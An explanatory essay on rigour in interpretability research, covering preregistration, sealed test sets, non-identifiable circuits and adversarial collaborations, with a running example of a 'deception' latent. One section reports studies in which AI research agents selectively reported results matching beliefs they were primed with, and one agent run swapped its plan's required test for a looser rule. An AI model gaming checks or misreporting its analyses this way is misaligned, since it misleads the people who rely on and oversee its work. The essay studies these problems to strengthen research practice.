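A researcher can publish a hash of a plan, which is a short string calculated from the file. Editing even one character of the file changes the hash. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash of its plan and the time the plan was frozen, to the second. But according to the paper, the only record of that time is in a private repository, so readers can confirm that they have the right plan but not when the researchers wrote it. Posting the hash publicly before the experiment would show that the plan existed by then, but it wouldn't rule out that the researchers had already run the experiment.

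*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a network keeps during training, trained three extra networks and left them unexamined until it had registered predictions to test on them. This is much more convincing than a promise not to look at familiar data. Few people could train extra frontier models, but a developer could register a claim about the next checkpoint before training reaches it. McCann's result complicates tests on separately trained networks, because a latent may not carry over from one to another without a rotation. The plan would have to say how the researcher will find the matching latent without using the test data.

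In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the AI model Claude compared the weights of two small networks, one honest and one trained to agree with the user, and named the attention head that it thought caused the difference. The researcher then checked the head on a sealed set of 200 prompts that Claude had never seen. Claude's answer counted as correct only if the head's attention to the user's suggestion was at least twice as high in the agreeable network, and at least 0.10 higher. Sealing the prompts kept Claude from adjusting its answer to fit them, but a sealed set, like any held-out data, works only once.

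Someone with no stake in whether the label is right can keep the test transcripts, run the posted code once and publish the output. This also protects an honest researcher from the suspicion of having looked at the transcripts beforehand. The outsider should receive the code before the researcher receives any results, and should report a crash as well as a score, so that a "bug fix" doesn't become a second attempt.

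### Agents that can run a hundred analyses

AI agents now carry out entire analyses, which makes selective reporting easy. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different beliefs. For example, when the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some agents' instructions described an opponent of immigration and others' described a supporter. All the instructions called for rigorous analysis, and none specified an answer. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

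The agents tended to report what they had been primed to believe. The gap between the two sides' results was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose a final model.

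Reviewers could not have caught this by reading the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel passed the report in 78 per cent of cases. Similar gaps remained even when the agents were all told which quantity to estimate. A preregistration for an agent therefore also has to cover the model, the exclusions and the choice of final result. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so 100 finished reports, drawing on 10,000 fitted models, would cost about $168.

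Agents do not always report selectively. In a test described in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers openly told two agents to look for the defensible result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and barely changed for the other. Some of the bias appeared in the conclusions instead. One run replaced the test its own plan required with a looser rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents in two case studies started with marketable claims and abandoned them for negative results. Two cases are few, but they suggest that selective reporting depends on the instructions and the setting.

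The greater problem is that readers usually can't tell. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discards. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test that could detect whether a system uses the test scores to choose its winner. The researchers gave the candidate with the best training results the worst test score, and the other way round, so a system that did this would pick the wrong candidate.

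Miao and colleagues propose measuring the problem that agents create by having many agents analyse the same data in different reasonable ways while software logs every path. The "m-value" is the share of paths that lead to a claim at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied the method to the human teams' work on immigration, 13.5 per cent of the published analyses were among the most extreme 5 per cent of paths. The method could show whether a "deception" latent looks good under most choices of layer and threshold or only under one. It assumes that the agents try the choices a sensible person would, but agents built on the same model may all overlook the same alternative.

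Software can also enforce a plan. In *SlowLab* (2026), a test of how agents handle long experiments they can't undo, the run would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes. The researchers had left the preregistration documents out of the lock and recorded their hashes afterwards, an oversight even a careful team can easily make. Software could hold an agent to its own plan in a similar way, by releasing the test data only after the agent had posted its hypothesis and analysis, then logging everything the agent did next.

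Such a lock would fail if a researcher could start fifty agents and publish only the one whose prediction came true. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, dealt with this by freezing an autonomous research system and reporting five consecutive runs, whatever they produced. One of the five was a pilot, which Fujimura included through a disclosed amendment to the plan. The article also describes how thirteen earlier development runs shaped the system.

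### A plan for one latent

The following plan is for the "deception" latent in the running example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Latent 48,213, in a named SAE and model checkpoint, is more active when the model knowingly says something false than when it says the same sentence truthfully. |
| Work so far | The researcher searched 65,536 latents on 100 pairs of transcripts, tried three labels and read 40 passages. Nobody has run the model on the new transcripts. |
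| New data | A colleague who hasn't seen the latent's examples will write 300 pairs: 100 ordinary conversations, 100 role-plays and 100 conversations in which the lie is unwelcome to the user. Both transcripts in a pair end with the same sentence. |
| Measure | The latent's highest activation on the final sentence. A tie counts as a miss. |
| Exclusions | Before anyone computes activations, a second colleague will reject pairs in which the sentence isn't clearly a lie in one transcript and honest in the other. The first colleague will replace them. |
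| Success | The latent is more active on the lie in at least 75 of the 100 pairs of each kind. |
| Failure | If any kind falls short, the researcher will withdraw the label "deception". A narrower label will need new data. |
| Null control | The researcher will repeat the search and the test on 20 copies of the model with randomised weights. No latent chosen from these copies may succeed on all three kinds. |
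| Steering | Turning the latent up to one stated strength will raise the share of false answers to 200 listed questions by at least 10 percentage points. If it doesn't, the researcher will not claim that the latent causes deception. |
| Who runs it | An outside group will hold the transcripts and run the posted code once. |
| Reporting | The group will publish every score, and the researcher will list every departure from the plan. |

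The three kinds of conversation test the rival labels from the first section. A latent that responds only to role-play should fail on the ordinary conversations, and one that responds to pleasing the user should fail on the unwelcome lies. Because the latent has to succeed on all three, the researcher doesn't need to correct for running three tests, as they would if one success were enough.

The threshold of 75 is well above what a single latent chosen beforehand would need for statistical significance. It excludes latents that are only slightly better than chance and gives some protection against cheating. If someone secretly tried all 65,536 latents on one set of 100 pairs, and none was related to lying, the chance that any would reach 75 would be about 2 per cent.

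The strict bar will also reject some useful latents. A latent that is right in 85 per cent of pairs of every kind would almost certainly pass, but one that is right in 80 per cent would fail on at least one kind about a quarter of the time. If the weaker latent would still be useful in a monitor, the researcher should lower the bar or ask for more pairs before posting the plan.

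## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A blind, preregistered study can produce reliable results that fit two incompatible explanations equally well. The plan for the "deception" latent included lies that the user wouldn't welcome, to guard against one rival label. Rival circuits are harder to separate, because several sets of components in one network may each be able to produce the behaviour.

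When several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, the data can't identify which one is correct. More data of the same kind can't resolve this non-identifiability, just as pooling more of Bem's experiments couldn't show whether psi or a shared bias produced their results.

### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

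$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and comparing the circuit's output with the network's. The last two columns show what happens when the researcher also forces one node to 1. Forcing a node outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
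|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the forced values show that the network uses both A and B.

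Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are present and each is sufficient for it. Overdetermination can make important components look useless. If components A and B are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing both destroys the behaviour. Something similar happens in language models, where later layers can compensate for an ablated component. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

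Underspecification is a different problem, in which the observations don't constrain the explanation enough. Suppose the researcher only records A and B and fits a probe $w_A A + w_B B$ to predict $X$. Because A and B are always equal, any weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly. The paper associates underspecification mainly with methods that only observe, such as probes and SAEs, and overdetermination with methods that intervene.

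Researchers usually address overdetermination with more revealing interventions, and underspecification by restricting the explanations they allow. For example, they can choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which gives nodes A and B exactly one half each. But this answer is unique only because of the rule the researcher chose, so it isn't evidence that the network gives A and B equal weight.

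### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted their activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, which makes more than 45,000 in all.

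They also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and looking for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each formula.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so these counts are hard to extrapolate to them.

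There is less disagreement than the counts suggest, though. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes OR or copies its first input. Those gates give different results only if the first input is 0 and the second is 1, and the earlier neurons never produce that combination. If we count two interpretations as different only when they give some neuron different values on at least one of the network's four possible inputs, the 24 shrink to six. Those six are still incompatible, and differ, for example, on whether a neuron in the second layer has already computed XOR.

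### Searching again and finding another circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether a search keeps finding the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this check on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three standard tasks. Their search method estimates how much each connection matters on each example, combines the estimates and keeps the most important connections.

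They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. Each one consisted of random draws from the original examples, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They measured the overlap between two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ as

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections. Overlap was higher, at about 0.79 to 0.80, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

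Changing the settings of the search could make a much larger difference. In one task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings for this task on one of the Llama models and compared each resulting circuit with a typical one. The typical circuit had 28 connections. One combination produced a circuit with 10, only three of which were also in the typical circuit. Each of these two circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of examples, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either.

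The overlap was even lower on the task of completing "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name, where one circuit shared only one connection with the typical circuit. But every circuit for that task on this model differed from the model on at least 69 per cent of examples, so these circuits are better described as poor explanations than as competing good ones.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from noise that better methods could remove. Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique either. In the network with two pathways, a search that always broke ties in favour of A would report the same circuit every time.

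### Different circuits or one mechanism?

Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The connections that seemed specific to one kind of word also helped with other kinds, and a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

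Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks that used two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two. So for the copying task, the circuits probably vary because of which spare connections the search happened to keep. This is a less serious problem than the rival algorithms for XOR.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both results could be right, because one study changed the words in the prompts and the other changed the method. A researcher with two different-looking circuits therefore has to test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they are competing explanations.

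Researchers can sometimes test every part of a proposed explanation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. Using three smaller models and similar questions, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is.

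Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Replacing a few neurons was often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two non-overlapping subsets could each change the model's preference. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. A paper could correctly report that replacing the 12 neurons can change the answer, but it would be wrong to imply that all 12 are needed.

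A complete search of this kind soon becomes impractical. A group of 18 neurons has 262,144 subsets, and a group of 40 has more than a trillion.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Researchers can also propose an algorithm first and look for its steps in the network. For the name task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to".

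To find this variable, a researcher trains an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into new coordinates and back. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher swaps the values of these coordinates between two sentences and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

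Most researchers use a linear map, which in effect rotates the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a map of unlimited complexity can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Because each input then has a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and produce an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect score may therefore depend on calculations in the map that the network never performs.

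The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but with a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues also reached 100 per cent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on fully trained models, and their scores roughly followed the model's improvement during training. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

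The flexible map's accuracy fell sharply when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Testing an alignment on new names is therefore useful, and so is a null run on random networks.

### Declaring what an explanation must do

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state three things about any explanation: the questions it must answer, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure error. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $N(q)$ is the network's answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the expected error is

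$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(N(q), S_e(q))\big]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one of those allowed has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Otherwise they should report every explanation that ties for the lowest error. If even the lowest error is high, none of the allowed explanations is adequate.

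In the network with two pathways, a researcher who checks only the output on ordinary inputs should report "A, B or both". If the researcher also checks what happens when values inside the network are forced, only "both" remains. As long as at least one allowed explanation fits every result, further tests can remove explanations from the list but not add any.

The choice of questions can change the conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27 per cent, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about another country also made almost no difference. The lead depended on the neurons being active, but the experiment gave no evidence that they held information about any particular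 city.

Declaring the questions doesn't stop a researcher from choosing ones that suit a favourite explanation, though it lets readers see the choice. A harder problem is that nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large network or know in advance which interventions will distinguish them. Researchers could reasonably search for a rival circuit instead, using different settings and excluding the original circuit's connections, and report the search even if it finds nothing.

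### What published circuits pass and fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a given example.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
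- **Minimality:** removing any connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr, so the correct circuit was known. The other four included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of computer code.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
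|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers. Both GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections, so the failures don't make them worthless. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20 per cent from the one for names, with little loss of faithfulness, so both contained a lot of unnecessary material.

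A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no significant departure from the ideal. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests can miss a real departure, especially when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

Overdetermination can also make the three ideals impossible to satisfy together. In the network with two pathways, the circuit with only A matches the network and has no unnecessary nodes, but B still produces the behaviour when A is removed. The circuit with both nodes accounts for the whole behaviour, but either node is redundant given the other. A circuit's failure to meet all three ideals may therefore reflect redundancy in the network rather than a mistake by the researcher.

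### One algorithm or a useful explanation

A realist would reply that a network's weights determine what it computes, so there is a fact about which algorithm it runs. On this view, if several explanations fit, the researcher hasn't tested the network enough. The network with two pathways supports this view, since forcing the nodes revealed the complete answer. But a realist still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, which implies that there is only one.

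On the realist view, a paper that claims to have found the circuit should name the most plausible rival circuits and report interventions that would give different results depending on which circuit is right. It should also explain why the components outside its proposed circuit don't matter. Simplicity alone is a poor reason to reject a rival with one more connection. Researchers who disagree about a circuit can use the same interventions to settle the dispute.

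Pragmatists reply that a useful explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which treat different quantities as fundamental but make identical predictions. On this view, a published circuit should come with a stated purpose and evidence that it serves that purpose on new inputs better than a random circuit or a simpler method would. The paper should call it "a circuit" and not claim that the network has no other way to produce the behaviour.

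This standard is lower for some purposes but not all. Forcing A to 1 is enough to trigger the behaviour in the two-pathway network, but preventing it requires disabling both A and B. If a developer removes a circuit for deception and declares the model safe, even a pragmatist should ask whether another circuit can still produce the lies.

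## Joint studies by people who disagree

Two groups with rival explanations can each publish careful, preregistered studies and still disagree, because each chooses tests that its own explanation should pass. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design and run one study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the name and used the method in disputes about his own work. Parapsychologists and their critics had begun working together by the 1980s.

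### What the two sides have to agree on

| What they settle beforehand | What either side could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Predictions that each side signs | Say afterwards that its theory never predicted that |
| One measure of success | Report whichever measure came out well |
| Shared control of the data | Suspect the other side of dropping or altering results |
| A result that would count against each side | Treat every outcome as compatible with its view |

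The hardest part is usually agreeing on which results would count against each side. Suppose a believer in the "deception" latent predicts that it will be more active on the lie in at least 75 of 100 new pairs of transcripts, none of them involving role-play. A sceptic who thinks the latent responds to role-play predicts 60 or fewer. A score of 80 would count against the sceptic, 52 against the believer, and 67 against both. If they had predicted only "a difference" and "no large difference", both could have claimed 67 as a success.

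### The ganzfeld truce

In 1985 Ray Hyman, a psychologist and critic of parapsychology, published a review of 42 ganzfeld telepathy experiments. He found that many researchers had run several tests and counted a success on any of them, and he found faults in randomisation and in the precautions against leakage. Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist who had run some of the experiments, replied by applying the same test to each of the 28 studies that reported the number of hits. Twelve were significant, whereas chance alone would have produced one or two.

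Hyman thought the studies with poor randomisation had better results, but Honorton found no such pattern. They had rated the faults differently, and both knew each study's results. No independent raters had scored the faults blind.

The *Journal of Parapsychology* had planned another round of argument between Hyman and Honorton, but the two talked over lunch at a conference in 1986 and decided to write a paper together instead. In *A Joint Communiqué* (Hyman and Honorton, 1986), Hyman conceded that selective reporting and multiple testing could not reasonably explain the overall result, and Honorton conceded that the experiments as a group had fallen short of ideal standards. They still disagreed about whether the result was evidence for psi, and left the verdict to future experiments by a wider range of researchers.

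Most of the statement sets standards for those experiments. Anyone who knows the target should stay away from the receiver until the judging is over. Experimenters should name the confirmatory tests in advance and report exactly how they chose the target. Someone else should recheck the statistics, since more than a fifth of the 28 studies contained statistical errors.

Honorton gave an example of how little the threshold for significance rises when an experimenter corrects for a second measure. In an experiment with 20 sessions, 9 hits are significant if hits are the only measure. An experimenter who also wants to use the target's rank among the four pictures, which gives credit for near misses, needs 10 hits or a slightly better total of ranks. Hyman suggested a null control in which the experimenter also compares each receiver's choice with the target from somebody else's session. With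 proper randomisation, those comparisons should succeed only as often as chance predicts.

However, the statement did not define failure. Under its terms, continued significant results from a variety of investigators would establish an anomaly, but it gave no minimum hit rate, number of sessions or formula for combining the studies, and these omissions caused trouble later.

Honorton had already started a new series in 1983, in which a computer chose the targets and managed the judging. By the time his laboratory lost its funding in 1989, 240 people had taken part in 354 sessions. Bem and Honorton (1994), in *Does Psi Exist?*, reported 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32 per cent (p = 0.002). They analysed one study separately because its participants tended to favour certain pictures.

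Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, praised these experiments and agreed that they met most of the joint standards, but he remained unconvinced. Although the series officially contained 11 studies, he counted them as one large experiment because they shared a laboratory, a set of targets and a procedure, so any hidden fault could have affected them all. He also thought the tests of randomisation were inadequate. Using data from Bem, he found a hit rate of 36 per cent for targets that had come up at least three times and 27 per cent for the others. This could be a sign of faulty randomisation, but Hyman had found the pattern by searching the data, so it needed a fresh test, just as a parapsychologist's secondary effect would.

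Milton and Wiseman (1999), in *Does Psi Exist?*, then combined 30 studies, with 1,198 sessions in total, from seven laboratories whose researchers could have read the joint statement before they started. The average effect was close to zero and not significant (p = 0.24). Milton and Wiseman also checked three secondary effects that Bem and Honorton had reported. They confirmed only one, that newcomers who had studied meditation or something similar scored higher, but they found no good evidence of it in the original reports.

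Proponents objected to Milton and Wiseman's method, which gave every study the same weight, so a series of 4 sessions counted as much as one of 100. Milton and Wiseman said they had chosen it in advance. According to *Stage 2 Registered Report*, the statistician Jessica Utts added up the sessions instead and found 327 hits, or 27 per cent, which is significant (p = 0.036). Hyman and Honorton had urged researchers to report their work in a form suitable for meta-analysis, but nobody had agreed on how to do the meta-analysis, so both sides could cite the same 30 studies as support.

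Neither total settles whether the new studies failed to replicate Honorton's. A hit rate of 27 per cent is lower than 32 per cent, but a rough comparison gives p = 0.09. Storm and Ertel (2001), in *Does psi exist?*, made a similar objection to Milton and Wiseman and assembled a larger collection of 79 studies with a positive average. In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, Patrizio Tressoldi and Lance Storm extended the collection to 2020 and found hit rates averaging 6.8 percentage points above chance, with no sign of decline.

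Hyman and Honorton therefore improved the experiments and narrowed the dispute for a while, but they did not settle it. Two years after their joint statement, a committee of the American National Research Council reported that 130 years of research had given no scientific justification for believing in psi. Hyman chaired the committee's parapsychology subcommittee, and Bem and Honorton complained that the report left out the points he had conceded.

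### Two experimenters in one laboratory

Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believes the evidence for psi, had each tested whether people can sense someone staring at them. Only Schlitz had found an effect. Parapsychologists call this kind of difference between researchers an experimenter effect. In October 1995 the two tried to find its cause by running the same experiment side by side at Wiseman's university.

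Wiseman and Schlitz describe 32 sessions in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring*. In each, the participant sat in one room with electrodes on two fingers, reading deliberately dull magazines. About 20 metres away, the experimenter watched a television picture of the participant for 16 periods of 30 seconds and looked away for another 16. An assistant had prepared possible orders for these periods. The experimenter picked an order only after leaving the participant's room, so they could not reveal it in conversation.

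Schlitz's participants showed a significant difference in skin response between the two kinds of period (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). The paper considers several explanations:

- A flaw in the method is possible, but it should have affected both sets of sessions.
- Participants could have cheated, but several would have had to do so, and they would have needed to learn the order or alter the computer files.
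- Either experimenter could have substituted false data, although both of them copied all the files at the end of each day.
- Schlitz might have had more gifted participants, or been better at putting people in the right frame of mind.
- Both experimenters might have used psi to get the results they wanted.

The list omits chance as an explanation. With two tests, the probability of at least one false positive is nearly 10 per cent. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared their two groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17), even though one group's result was significant and the other's was not. The experiment therefore gave only weak evidence of an experimenter effect.

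The experiment is often described as stronger than it was. Most participants went to whichever experimenter was free, and an experimenter's friend or colleague could be directed to a particular experimenter. *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, an influential 2014 Slate Star Codex essay, says instead that the sessions were randomly assigned, and that Schlitz found strong evidence of psychic powers. The essay argues convincingly that a researcher's allegiance can affect results in ways that large samples and preregistration don't correct, but this experiment is a poor demonstration of it.

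The pair repeated the experiment at Schlitz's laboratory in California. Psi Encyclopedia's article *Richard Wiseman* reports that Schlitz again found an effect (p = 0.05) and Wiseman again did not. Chance was now a less plausible explanation, since a researcher would reach p = 0.05 in both experiments only once in 400 attempts if there were no real effect. They then ran a third experiment to find out whether the difference came from how they treated participants. It produced no significant results, so there was no difference to explain.

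In *Of two minds*, Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues offer two explanations for the results of the three experiments. Either something about the last experiment disrupted a real psychic effect, or the earlier results came from chance or an undetected flaw and the last result was correct. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, but Schlitz and Wiseman had not agreed beforehand that a null result would rule out the first. They were at least now arguing about data they had collected together instead of about each other's laboratories.

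Their first design also had a weakness that interpretability researchers could easily avoid. The same person greeted the participant and did the staring, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two roles. Suppose two groups test one latent, and the label "deception" succeeds for one group and fails for the other. The cause could be the passages each group wrote or the way each group judged them. If both groups judge all the passages without knowing who wrote which, they can compare all four combinations of writer and judge. A label that succeeds only on one group's passages, whoever judges them, probably depends on something about those passages. Passages are also easy to assign at random, unlike participants who come to the laboratory as friends of an experimenter.

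### Fifteen believers and fourteen sceptics

The Transparent Psi Project, led by Zoltan Kekecs in Budapest, was a far more thorough attempt at a joint test. It repeated Bem's experiment that used two curtains and erotic pictures. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a panel of 29 researchers, including Bem, reviewed the design. Fifteen of them accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 rejected it. After two rounds of changes, the panel agreed that the method was sound and protected against questionable research practices. The process took about nine months.

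The panel also approved in advance a conclusion for each possible outcome. The team would support either side only if four statistical tests all agreed, and would check them only at five fixed points, the first after 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. If people could find the picture 51 per cent of the time, the plan had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting it. But if the true rate were 50.2 per cent, the team would wrongly conclude in favour of chance more than half the time.

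Neither side had to trust the other with the data. The software ran on a central server and sent the results straight to a public repository in batches of about five participants, with a permanent record of every change. Anyone could follow the running total online. Experimenters had to film a practice session and repeat it until they followed the script, and outside auditors checked the procedure and the software. One auditor found that the server had been overwriting its login records every few days, but judged undetected tampering very unlikely because of the many other checks.

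Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people. They found the picture 49.89 per cent of the time, compared with 53.07 per cent in Bem's original experiment. All four tests favoured chance at the first checkpoint, so the study stopped there. With this many trials the standard error is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{37{,}836}} \approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the result was less than half a standard error below 50 per cent and more than four below 51. Bem's original figure would have been about 12 standard errors above chance.

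The project also provided a check on the pattern from the first staring experiments. Most laboratory leaders had little belief in the paranormal, but Tressoldi, who led the Padua laboratory, scored 23 out of 36 on a questionnaire measuring that belief. The only experimenter there scored 22 and tested 291 people. Across the project, participants did no better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal. Few experimenters were strong believers, however, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

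The conclusion that the panel had approved in advance still allowed that psi might be very rare, extremely small or dependent on some unknown condition. The believers had agreed to a fair test of this procedure, but they hadn't agreed to give up their belief in psi if it failed. The project showed, as well as one study can, that Bem's curtain experiment run in this way is unlikely to give evidence of psi. Later online experiments by Walleczek and colleagues didn't find Bem's effect either.

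There is little sign that anyone changed their mind about psi. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project*, Tressoldi responded that the participants should have been specially selected and in a different state of consciousness. Dean Radin argued that strict preregistration and recording are unsuitable for subtle psychological effects, because they assume that observing something doesn't change it. Tressoldi's objection can be tested in another experiment, but Radin's would excuse a failure in any well-controlled experiment, so someone who holds his view would have little reason to change their mind if a joint study failed.

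Nine months of negotiation is too long for an ordinary claim about a latent, but interpretability researchers could easily copy the data handling. Two groups could have their software post each activation and score to a public repository as soon as it exists. Neither group could then drop a bad run without anyone noticing, although someone could still do extra runs elsewhere. Kekecs and colleagues warn that live results can break blinding, so the groups would have to hide until the end which transcripts were deceptive.

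### Two theories of consciousness

In a large neuroscience study, supporters of two well-known theories of consciousness signed predictions that might fail. The Cogitate Consortium published the study in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of unified causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the help of the prefrontal cortex.

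Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed on the design and on what different results would mean, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images for different lengths of time. If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back of the brain should have stayed synchronised for as long as the image was visible. If global workspace theory was right, the prefrontal cortex should have shown a burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation, and the second burst was mostly missing. Other predictions of each theory were correct.

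The leading supporters of each theory did not abandon it. An early announcement of the results in 2023 had already led more than 100 researchers to sign an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage presenting it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. They also argued that the predictions tested in the experiment came from particular theorists and didn't follow from the theory's central claims.

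Any adversarial collaboration has a serious problem if a prediction doesn't follow from the theory it is supposed to test, because the theory's supporters then lose little when the prediction fails and deserve little credit when it succeeds. Each side should therefore write down the reasoning that connects its theory to each prediction, and let the other side attack that reasoning before anyone collects data.

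### Is the direction an illusion?

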